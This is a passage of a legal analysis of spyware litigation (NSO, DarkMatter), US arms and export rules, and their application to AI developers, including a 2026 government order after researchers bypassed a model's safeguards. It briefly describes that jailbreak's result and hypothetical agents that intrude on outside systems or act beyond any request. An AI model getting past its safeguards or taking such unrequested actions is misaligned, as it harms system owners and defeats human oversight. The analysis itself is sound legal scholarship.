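The injunction is a bigger threat to NSO than the money. In October 2025 Hamilton approved a ban on developing, selling or using technology that uses or imitates WhatsApp, on reverse-engineering its code and on creating new accounts. NSO must also delete the WhatsApp-related code it holds. Opening an account is normally lawful, but Hamilton banned it because NSO had used accounts to prepare its attacks. She told WhatsApp to clarify whether a further ban on collecting data covered data on users' phones. She removed a clause against using WhatsApp for illegal purposes because it only required NSO to obey the law. She also refused to extend the order to Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other platforms.

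NSO had objected that the injunction would let one American judge dictate surveillance methods to every country. Hamilton replied that NSO's sovereign customers were not parties to the case, and had WhatsApp rewrite the draft injunction to exclude them expressly. An NSO spokesperson, quoted by CyberScoop, welcomed the exclusion and said that customers would continue to use the company's technology.

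It is unclear how much the exclusion helps them. NSO may not build or sell a new way in through WhatsApp, and the old ways stopped working each time WhatsApp changed its software. A customer who depends on the vendor for repairs therefore gains little from being exempt. Hamilton also relied on the exclusion when she considered whether the injunction served the public interest. She set aside any legitimate police work that foreign governments do with Pegasus, reasoning that the injunction didn't bind them. That seems to me the most vulnerable step in the order, because a ban on the supplier can hamper its customers without binding them.

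NSO told the court that the injunction would put its "entire enterprise at risk" and could force it out of business, since Pegasus is its flagship product. This is compatible with its claim that only clients operate Pegasus, because the injunction stops development and sales as well as use. But Hamilton saw the argument as further evidence that the harm would continue. When asked whether NSO still tried to get around WhatsApp's security, its head of research had answered, "this is our business". WhatsApp's lawyers compared the company to a safecracker who still had all his tools. NSO maintained that it no longer installed Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers, and that collecting messages from phones by other means was lawful.

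NSO asked for a pause on the injunction while it appealed. Two of its reasons were that the injunction threatened its existence and its future U.S. government work (CyberScoop, *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*). Hamilton refused in December 2025. According to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025), she did not think NSO had made a strong showing that it would win on liability.

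Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta announced that it would ask the court to hold NSO in contempt. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reports that Meta had disrupted attempts linked to NSO to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. Meta's evidence was a declaration by one of its investigators, who had found 23 new accounts with technical signatures that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp withheld the details of how he found them to avoid teaching spyware companies how to hide.

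Hamilton rejected the contempt request on October 16. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes her as saying WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. Contempt requires clear and convincing proof. A lawyer at Access Now objected that requiring such detail would give the spyware industry "complete impunity". That is too strong, since WhatsApp could try again with more detail, but the decision is in tension with Hamilton's earlier injunction ruling, in which she agreed that NSO's secrecy unfairly left WhatsApp to work out how NSO was collecting messages.

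### The arguments on appeal

NSO has appealed the rulings on liability, the injunction and damages to the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-7380), according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Written arguments were still being filed in mid-2026, and no decision had appeared by early December.

According to Access Now, NSO argues that police and intelligence agencies are "going dark" as encryption spreads and that Pegasus is essential to them. NSO cites a licence the FBI bought, and says that Pegasus cannot target American phone numbers. Access Now and its co-signatories answer that the FBI licensed Pegasus only for testing and never used it in an investigation, and that Americans abroad often use foreign numbers. Attackers used Pegasus against eleven US diplomats in Uganda. The US government has had NSO on a trade blacklist since November 2021.

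American investors recently bought control of NSO, but the brief's signatories expect little to change. A US private equity firm owned the company from 2014 to 2019, when Pegasus was used against Mexican journalists and associates of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Israel would also continue to regulate the company.

NSO gave the district court little evidence that Pegasus was useful. Its expert on law enforcement conceded that he had never seen Pegasus in use and knew of its successes from public sources such as newspaper articles. Judge Hamilton disregarded the press reports that both sides submitted, whether about captured criminals or hacked journalists. She found no evidence that anyone had used Pegasus for law enforcement inside the United States.

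The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that companies involved in developing and deploying spyware can be liable under the federal and California hacking laws. If the Ninth Circuit accepts that argument in general terms, it may never need to decide who operated Pegasus. NSO has a better chance if the court focuses on which computer the information came from, because Hamilton avoided that question.

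### When the people under surveillance sue

The Knight Institute also represents victims of Pegasus, with much less success. Carlos Dada and other members of El Faro, a news organisation in El Salvador, sued NSO in the same California district in November 2022. Pegasus had infected their phones at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. They wanted the court to make NSO delete the information and name the client that had ordered the spying.

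A judge dismissed the journalists' case in March 2024, calling it "entirely foreign" and ruling that it belonged in another country. The Ninth Circuit revived it in a split decision on July 8, 2025 (Mealey's, *Split 9th Circuit Vacates Dismissal Of Journalists' Pegasus Spyware Suit*, 2025). On September 30, 2026, the district court dismissed it again. The journalists had argued that the attacks used infrastructure in California, but they failed to convince the court that it had jurisdiction, according to Smalley's *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (2026). They intend to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

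Courts also dismissed suits by Khashoggi's widow and by an Italian living in the Caribbean, at least in part because of where the plaintiffs or the attacks were. When NSO cited these cases against WhatsApp, Hamilton answered that the key difference was the plaintiffs' citizenship and residence. WhatsApp is an American company based in her district. NSO therefore lost to WhatsApp but has so far defeated suits over the same product by the people whose phones it helped to open. No court has decided that NSO treated those people lawfully.

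A leak from another spyware company, Intellexa, bears more directly on who operates such tools. In December 2025 Amnesty International published an analysis of the leaked material, including a training video that appeared to show Intellexa staff connecting remotely to live systems that government customers used to run its Predator spyware. A vendor with that access could see whom its customers were targeting, and would find it hard to claim it didn't know. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people linked to Intellexa over the use of Predator in Greece, a first-instance verdict open to appeal. These criminal convictions of individuals do not settle what the company would owe a victim in a civil suit.

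### What carries over to AI

Suppose a customer asks a developer to break into a hospital's network without permission, and the developer's agent does so. If both knew the plan, a court could treat them as conspirators and, like Hamilton, leave open which of them operated the agent. The hospital's claim would be simpler than WhatsApp's in one respect, because the hospital never gave the developer any access, while WhatsApp had let NSO send messages like any other user.

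The case helps much less with an agent that strays into an outside laboratory's computers during a lawful test. Nobody agreed to that intrusion, and the hacking law requires intent. NSO, by contrast, built Pegasus to enter phones secretly and rebuilt it when WhatsApp shut it out. A developer would be closer to NSO's position if its staff saw the laboratory's defences stop the agent and then trained it to get past them.

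Selling API access is less like NSO's business, provided that the developer doesn't know what a customer is planning, because the sale alone is not an agreement to hack. The developer's role becomes much more like NSO's if it adapts the model to a particular target's defences and keeps it working as those defences change, whatever the contract calls the service.

The contract ruling could apply even to a developer that releases a model's weights, because NSO broke WhatsApp's terms while building its tool. If a developer took a platform's software apart to train or test a model, after accepting terms that forbade this, it could be liable before anyone downloaded the model. But the ruling depends on a contract, and most people harmed by an AI system will not have one with its developer.

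Many victims will not own the computers involved either. The hospital could claim the cost of repairing its network, but its patients, whose records the attacker copied, would be in a position more like that of El Faro's journalists. The patients would have one advantage over the journalists if the developer were based in California, because it could not argue that courts there lacked jurisdiction over it. They would still have to find a law that protects them and prove that they suffered a loss themselves.

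An injunction as broad as the one against NSO would be harder to get against the developer of a general-purpose model. Hamilton gave little weight to NSO's survival because its business was built around getting past other people's security. A court asked to shut down a model that millions of people use for lawful work would also have to consider those users. It could more easily order the developer to cut off one customer or block one kind of task.

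The hospital's main difficulty may be proof, as it was for WhatsApp in the contempt dispute. The hospital would see the intrusion only from outside, while the developer's logs would contain the record of who gave which instruction. The hospital could demand those logs in a lawsuit, and a developer that withheld them would risk a sanction like NSO's. If the attacker had run released weights on a private machine, the developer would have no logs to provide.

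## When do US arms rules regulate help rather than goods?

NSO needs export licences from Israel. An American company that hacked phones for a foreign government would probably need permission from the US State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These regulations control weapons exports and also some kinds of help to foreigners, called "defense services". A company can need a licence for the help even if it ships nothing.

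Under ITAR, providing regulated help without a license is itself a violation, even if the customer uses the help lawfully. By contrast, the tests in *Taamneh* and *Cox* make a supplier liable only if a customer does wrong and the supplier knew or intended it. Only the US government can enforce the ITAR rule, so people whom the customer harms have to sue under some other law.

### The Munitions List and the three kinds of defense service

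The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers ITAR, which implements the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Its central part is the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories range from firearms to submarines and include military electronics and some software. Anything on the list is a "defense article". The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), an August 2026 rule on civil aircraft with missile defences, explains that items belong on the list if they give a critical military or intelligence advantage or, for weapons, have an inherently military function. The Commerce Department regulates most other sensitive exports under separate rules.

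US arms rules define a "defense service" in three parts (*Defense service*, 22 CFR § 120.32). One part covers helping foreign persons with defense articles, at every stage from design and manufacture through repair to "operation" and "use". A contractor who flies a military drone for a foreign air force, or teaches its pilots, therefore provides a defense service.

Help can be regulated even when the item worked on is ordinary. The State Department gives the example of aircraft brakes that fall under the Commerce Department's rules. Repairing those brakes for a foreign person is a defense service if they are installed in an aircraft on the Munitions List, because the repair helps to maintain the aircraft. The August rule took some civil aircraft with missile defences off the list, so this no longer applies to them.

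The rules also cover furnishing technical data, which is broadly the information someone needs to design, build, operate or repair a defense article. Technical data excludes information in the public domain and general principles taught in schools and universities. A company can furnish technical data without sending anything abroad, such as by showing a drawing to a foreign engineer in Texas.

The remaining part covers military training of foreign "units and forces, regular and irregular", including correspondence courses, publications, exercises and military advice. It does not mention defense articles, so a retired officer who teaches a foreign battalion to plan an ambush may need a licence even without handling a weapon.

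Section 124.1 of ITAR requires approval for a defense service even if everything the American relies on is in the public domain. A foreign army could read public manuals for free, but it may gain a lot from someone who picks out the relevant parts and applies them to its problem. An AI developer might argue that its model only repeats what anyone can find online, which would be a good answer to an accusation of furnishing technical data but a poor one to an accusation of assistance or training.

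### Registration, agreements and penalties

Anyone in the United States who is in the business of furnishing defense services must register with the Directorate, and furnishing them once is enough to count as being in the business. Registration doesn't authorise any particular job, so the company normally also needs the Directorate to approve a technical assistance agreement, a contract with the foreign customer that describes the help and its limits. The Directorate can add its own conditions.

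The broadest recent exemption covers many transfers among authorised users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. In a final rule of December 2025, the State Department added wording that identifies British and Australian government departments as eligible recipients.

A wilful violation of the Act is a crime, with a maximum of 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. The State Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum civil penalty is more than $1.2 million per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The department can also bar a violator from the arms trade, which may matter more to a company with other defence customers.

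### Project Raven

The best-known prosecution over unlicensed hacking services concerns Project Raven, a surveillance programme run for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Judge Karin Immergut, 2025) summarises the background in a lawsuit by one of the programme's alleged targets, taking the complaint's allegations as true. In about 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Maryland company, which recruited people from the US intelligence agencies. CyberPoint's US licences allowed it to provide defensive cybersecurity but not to hack individuals.

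Between December 2015 and February 2016, the UAE moved the programme to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, three managers who had worked for CyberPoint, joined it. As a foreign company, DarkMatter was not directly subject to the same US laws, but its American staff still were.

At DarkMatter the three allegedly developed Karma, a system that broke into iPhones through Apple's iMessage without the owner clicking on anything. Baier bought the software exploit behind it from one US company. Apple fixed the relevant flaws in September 2016, and by about October Baier had bought another exploit from a US company. NSO similarly rebuilt Pegasus after each WhatsApp update.

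On September 14, 2021, the Justice Department announced an agreement with the three managers, whom it charged with conspiring to violate the Arms Export Control Act and ITAR, and with conspiring to commit computer fraud and access device fraud. The unlicensed defense services it alleged included supporting, directing and supervising the creation of hacking systems for the UAE government. According to the department, the managers were told several times that this work needed a State Department license and continued without one.

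Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, a total of $1,685,000. They also permanently gave up their security clearances and accepted limits on future work. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years. The three signed a statement of facts, but because they settled, no court decided whether the prosecutors' reading of "defense service" was right.

Even so, the case shows that the department reads the rule to count supervision as a service. Working for a foreign company did not protect the managers. Immergut notes that the three were on temporary assignment to a UAE government intelligence group during the handover, though they stayed in the same building and kept their DarkMatter email addresses and benefits. An American AI engineer who works inside a foreign ministry could be in a similar position, whichever company employs the engineer.

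### Alhathloul v. DarkMatter

Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, sued DarkMatter and the three managers in federal court in Oregon in December 2021. She alleges that they hacked her iPhone and gave her the code name "Purple Sword". UAE authorities arrested her in March 2018 and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where she says interrogators tortured her and mentioned details of her private communications.

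Alhathloul couldn't sue over the missing licence, so her claims rest mainly on the federal hacking law that WhatsApp used against NSO. Immergut (2023) dismissed her original complaint because it did not show enough connection with the United States. The amended complaint adds that DarkMatter took data from her phone while she was visiting the United States between November 28 and December 2, 2017, and gives more detail on how the company bought exploits and used American services to disguise its traffic.

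On August 12, 2025, Immergut allowed the hacking claims to proceed, including a claim that the defendants conspired with Emirati officials. A few months earlier, the Ninth Circuit had made it easier to sue over data taken through the internet. The defendants invoked the act of state doctrine, which stops American courts from declaring a foreign government's official acts invalid. Immergut declined to apply it to the conspiracy claim at this stage because the defendants had not clearly shown that she would have to invalidate such an act. But she dismissed a claim of persecution under the Alien Tort Statute, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco* has since made such claims much harder to revive.

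The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represents Alhathloul, says her case has got further than any previous human rights case of this kind under the hacking law. It has also got further than the suit by El Faro's journalists. But Alhathloul still has to prove that DarkMatter hacked her phone while she was in the country.

DarkMatter Group (2025) and the three managers asked for permission to appeal immediately on jurisdiction, and Alhathloul opposed the request that September. DarkMatter filed its answer to the complaint on October 1. The Center for Justice and Accountability, which also represents Alhathloul, lists the case as active on its page *U.S. Export of Cybersurveillance to Repressive Regimes*.

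### The 2024 proposal to widen the definition

Project Raven involved hacking systems, which are easier to connect to the Munitions List than an analyst's advice. In July 2024 the State Department proposed a rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), that would control much more intelligence and military help, whether or not it involved a defense article.

The proposal would first add "consulting", "disabling" and "degradation" to the part of the definition that covers assistance. The State Department presents these additions as clarifications. In its view, the present definition already covers a cyberattack that disables a weapon without destroying it. It also considers training to include giving foreigners the tools to train themselves. If that is right, an American developer that built an AI instructor for a foreign army could be furnishing training even if its staff never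 met the soldiers.

The larger change would add two entries to the Munitions List. One would cover paid assistance, expressly including analysis, that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities" for a foreign government, unit or force, or for its proxies or agents. The other would cover help, paid or unpaid, with organising military or paramilitary forces, with planning, leading or evaluating their operations, or with improving their capabilities through advice or training.

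The State Department calls its method "catch and release" because each entry starts broad and then exempts particular activities. Both entries exempt activities such as translation, legal and administrative services, and teaching general science. The intelligence entry also exempts information technology services for ordinary business activities, and the department mentions cloud infrastructure and software sold as a service in its explanation.

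These exemptions would be awkward to apply to AI. A foreign intelligence agency might ask a model to translate a batch of intercepted letters and assess who is planning to meet whom. The translation would be exempt and the assessment probably would not. Because the model could produce both in a single answer, the developer would have to decide in advance whether it was selling translation or analysis.

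The intelligence entry's compensation requirement is another difficulty. The State Department added it to leave out volunteers, such as hobbyists who comment on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine. Compensation can also be a gift or a political favour. A free chatbot might fall outside the entry unless the developer got something measurable in return, and it is unclear whether a user's data would count. The department asked the public for alternatives to the requirement.

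Defence companies and industry groups objected that the proposal was too broad and unclear and would lengthen the wait for licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates, ITAR Changes* (2025). The objection about breadth has merit, since much ordinary professional work "supports" a government's intelligence activities in some way. The State Department predicted few licence applications and minimal costs, reasoning that few companies offer such help and most of those already need a licence for related work. That prediction looks weaker for AI, because a developer can sell analysis to many governments at once without sending anyone abroad.

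The department planned to issue a final rule by September 2025, then by December, but missed both dates. The Code of Federal Regulations still contained the old definition on June 8, 2026, and the aircraft rule that followed in August did not change it. The new entries are therefore still proposals, although the department's comments on disabling weapons show how it already interprets the law.

### Does running an AI model for a foreign customer count?

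Section 120.32 raises three questions: whether the work involves a defense article or military training, whether the recipient is a foreign person, and whether the developer is the one furnishing the help. Neither the definition nor the 2024 proposal mentions AI, so the answers below are inferences from rules that officials wrote with engineers and instructors in mind.

A foreign air force might use a developer-operated AI service to diagnose faults in its fighter jets. The developer's agent would read the fault reports and give the crews repair instructions. This looks like assistance with maintenance because the jets are on the Munitions List, the air force is a foreign person, and the developer's own system does the diagnosis. The developer should therefore expect to need approval.

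The model does not have to be a defense article, just as the brakes in the State Department's example were ordinary parts. The definition also does not require the jets to be American. If the agent also planned the jets' missions, it would be helping to operate and use them, and its plans might count as military advice too.

Intelligence work is harder to classify because it may not involve a weapon. The closest entry on the Munitions List covers electronic systems and software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that collect, exploit or analyse signals from the electromagnetic spectrum. In a separate rule of August 2026, the State Department kept software and analysis in that entry until August 30, 2028. The department has relied on such temporary measures since 2015 because exporters might otherwise conclude that some intelligence-analysis software was exempt.

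A general-purpose model is unlikely to meet that description, since ITAR's test for "specially designed" leaves out most software developed for general use. A version the developer built to sort intercepted signals might well meet it. Running an unmodified model on a foreign agency's files could therefore fall outside the present rule but within the 2024 proposal.

The same gap exists for the hospital break-in. If a foreign government asks a developer to hack an enemy's air-defence radar, the target is a defense article and the State Department would treat disabling it as a defense service. A hospital's computers are not defense articles, so the developer would need a licence under the present definition only if something else brought the work within it, such as an intrusion system specially designed for intelligence. The hacking laws would apply in both cases.

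With API access, it is hard to say whether the developer is furnishing the help. Suppose the air force opens an account and builds its own maintenance tool. The developer could argue that it sells computing to everybody and that the air force is helping itself. But the definition has no exception for automated help, and civil penalties do not depend on whether the developer knew who the customer was.

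The proposed exemption for information technology can support either reading. It suggests that the State Department does not want to license ordinary cloud services. But an exemption is needed only if the main rule might otherwise apply, and this one would cover only the new intelligence entry. The developer of a general API who gives the air force no special support probably has a reasonable defence, though no court appears to have tested it.

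The defence gets weaker as the developer does more for the customer. If its engineer works alongside the air force and adapts the tool to a particular jet, the engineer is furnishing assistance in person. If one of the model's answers contains unpublished details of how to repair a missile, the developer may have furnished technical data, even if nobody at the company has seen the answer. It is unclear whether an answer is in the public domain if the model assembles it from public sources but nobody has published it in that form.

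Releasing model weights fits the definition of a defense service least well. In its 2024 proposal, the State Department notes that exporting software alone is not a defense service under either the present assistance limb or the proposed intelligence entry. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model for anyone to download is not obviously assisting any particular foreign person. It could still provide a defense service later by helping a foreign army fine-tune its copy for a weapon. Publishing the weights could itself be an unlicensed export if they, or technical data that users could extract from them, were on the Munitions List.

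None of this applies to a purely domestic customer. Running a model for the US military is not a defense service, however dangerous the task, because the US military is not a foreign person. But under ITAR, most foreign citizens without permanent residence or refugee status are foreign persons even while in the United States, and so are foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A developer that helps an American defense contractor may therefore need to know which of the contractor's staff will receive the help.

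A company that is unsure can ask the State Department whether its product is on the Munitions List or request an advisory opinion. The State Department describes such submissions as confidential, so one developer's answer may not help others much. Public guidance would be most useful on API access and on agents that take steps nobody requested. For example, if a developer runs an agent for a foreign shipping company and the agent decides on its own to repair a naval radar, the developer may have furnished a defense service that nobody intended.

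## Do export controls reach hosted models and downloadable weights?

Most sensitive American exports that are not weapons fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The arms export rules (ITAR) require licenses for some kinds of help, even when no item is exported, but the EAR mainly control items: goods, software and technology. A customer who uses a hosted model receives answers, while the weights stay on the host's computers. For years BIS's guidance implied that giving a customer this kind of access did not export the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to treat such access as an export, then withdrew the order before any court had ruled on it.

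### What counts as an export

The EAR define technology, roughly, as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A company exports technology or source code by sending it abroad or, much as under ITAR, by releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats such a release, called a deemed export, like a shipment to that person's home country.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily "release" the technology in it, and that merely having potential access to technology is not a release either. Deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

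BIS took a similar approach to cloud computing in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. A provider that lets foreign customers use software on its servers, without giving them source code or technology, is not exporting the software. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies widely relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website that June. The opinions predate today's AI models, but API access works in much the same way as the cloud services they covered.

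A developer-operated service looks even less like an export of the model, since the customer may never interact with the model. But sending the developer's report to a customer abroad could be an export of technology if the report explained, for instance, how to make a restricted chip, even if a model had written all of it.

The EAR cover some activities as well as items. Section 744.6 requires US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting certain foreign activities, including work on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia. Support includes providing a service that they know may help those activities. An American developer that knowingly ran a model for Chinese military intelligence would therefore probably need a licence, whether or not hosted access is an export. Section 744.6 is the part of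 the EAR most similar to the rules on defense services, but it is much narrower and would not normally cover help for an allied country's intelligence agencies.

### The AI Diffusion rule and what exists now

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who met security conditions access to the best American models and chips. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first export classification for model weights.

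That classification covered closed weights if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It excluded published weights, however powerful, because the EAR generally do not apply to technology that is already public. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best published one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. As published models improved, the controls would have covered fewer closed ones.

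The rule would have restricted a developer from copying its weights to a data centre abroad. On an ordinary reading, it would not have stopped the developer from keeping the weights in the United States and selling API access to foreigners. Mayer Brown similarly says that the rule extended controls to weights, not to models as such.

Developers never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind it. Accounts of its formal status differ. Harvard Law Review says BIS rescinded the rule, while the law firm Greenberg Traurig says BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. In practice, the plan to license weights was over, but older controls on chips remained. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced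 Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company will use them elsewhere.

BIS went further with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop companies from evading chip controls by renting machines in third countries.

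The licence is for the chips in the data centre, although BIS calls this a rule on remote access, so BIS did not need to say that a Chinese company receives an export whenever it logs in. The rule is also about computing power, so it would not obviously apply to someone in Shanghai who sends a few questions to a hosted model.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarises remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its banking committee, and by June it had gone no further. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

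Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department needs new authority to regulate remote access. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about authority an agency already has. The bill might not settle the matter for AI, since the government would still have to show that the hosted model is an item the EAR cover.

### Eighteen days in June

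Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws. The June order did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. That earlier model is easy to confuse with the June releases, and the law firm HSF Kramer, for example, calls it Mythos 5.

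The government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

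Anthropic controlled the servers but had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could not block only the people the government had named, so it switched off both models for everyone. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that wants to obey such an order without cutting off everyone may have to learn more about all its customers in advance.

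On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models, writing that a licence was "no longer required" for either, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

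Anthropic had changed Fable in the meantime. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these promises as cooperation, and it is unclear whether the government had made any of them a condition.

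### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for something that previously required none. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and it sometimes follows them with a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

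The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Section 744.22 seems a poor basis for the order. It concerns a short list of countries, whereas the order covered a Canadian programmer as much as a Russian intelligence officer. This objection holds even if using a hosted model is an export. A letter confined to the listed countries would have been much easier to defend.

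Section 4817 has no such list, but it calls for an interagency process to identify the technologies that need controlling. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and did not need any. "Is informed" letters in general may not need review, but the government would still have to show that it had properly identified models like Fable as an emerging technology. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not specify which controlled item the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

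Both provisions also require an export or a transfer. Harvard Law Review suggests that the government could cite distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. A rival that asks enough questions can obtain some of the model's abilities without seeing its weights. But ordinary users do not do this, and BIS has not treated object code as a deemed export merely because someone could reverse-engineer it.

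The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that individual answers could be controlled technology. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer, and it may well be right for some answers. But it does not fit the June letter, which imposed a licence requirement on the models and did not identify any answers.

The government's practical case is stronger than its legal one. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable ran on the same model behind safeguards. If somebody had found a reliable way around those safeguards, a public rulemaking lasting months would have been too slow. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models had some basis in the public record. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's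 own risk evaluation, which is the responsibility of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The government has not published that evaluation, and Anthropic's account is quite different. The Amazon researchers got Fable to find several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

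Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, and even strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap. But if the results are right, the report the government acted on revealed only abilities that foreigners could find elsewhere. Anthropic did not object to government power in principle, but it wanted a transparent process, set by statute, that would let officials block an unsafe model on technical grounds. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be limited to private, one-off orders.

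A court might have answered some of these questions. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in Washington, D.C. The company employed developers in Canada and had lost access to Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that it had a contractual right to use the model. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company describing the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that no export classification covered access to hosted models.

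Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. As a result, no court has decided whether hosted access can be an export. The episode may still influence developers. A June 2 executive order invites them to show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release, and describes participation as voluntary. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that developers were now aware of them.

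### Why nobody can recall published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, people around the world could have had copies by the time Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, and Anthropic could not have recalled them. The new classifier would not have helped much either, because anyone running a private copy could have left it out.

Unpublished weights are probably technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If so, the Commerce Department could try to stop a developer from sending them abroad or posting them online, though a ban on publication would raise free-speech objections. Once the weights are public, the EAR generally no longer cover them. Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable might qualify for the exception for published software because so many people used it. That seems doubtful, because those people used the software without receiving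 a copy.

Publishing a model's weights therefore puts it beyond the reach of an order like the one in June. This gives developers a regulatory incentive to publish, similar to the one Nobel and colleagues see in negligence law. The advantage is limited, because a government can still punish the developer or try to stop its next release.

In July 2026, American and Chinese officials were both considering such steps. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply, were "on the table". Moonshot had just announced a powerful new model, Kimi K3, and planned to publish its weights on July 27. The Chinese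 government was also reportedly considering restricting the export of new open-weight models.

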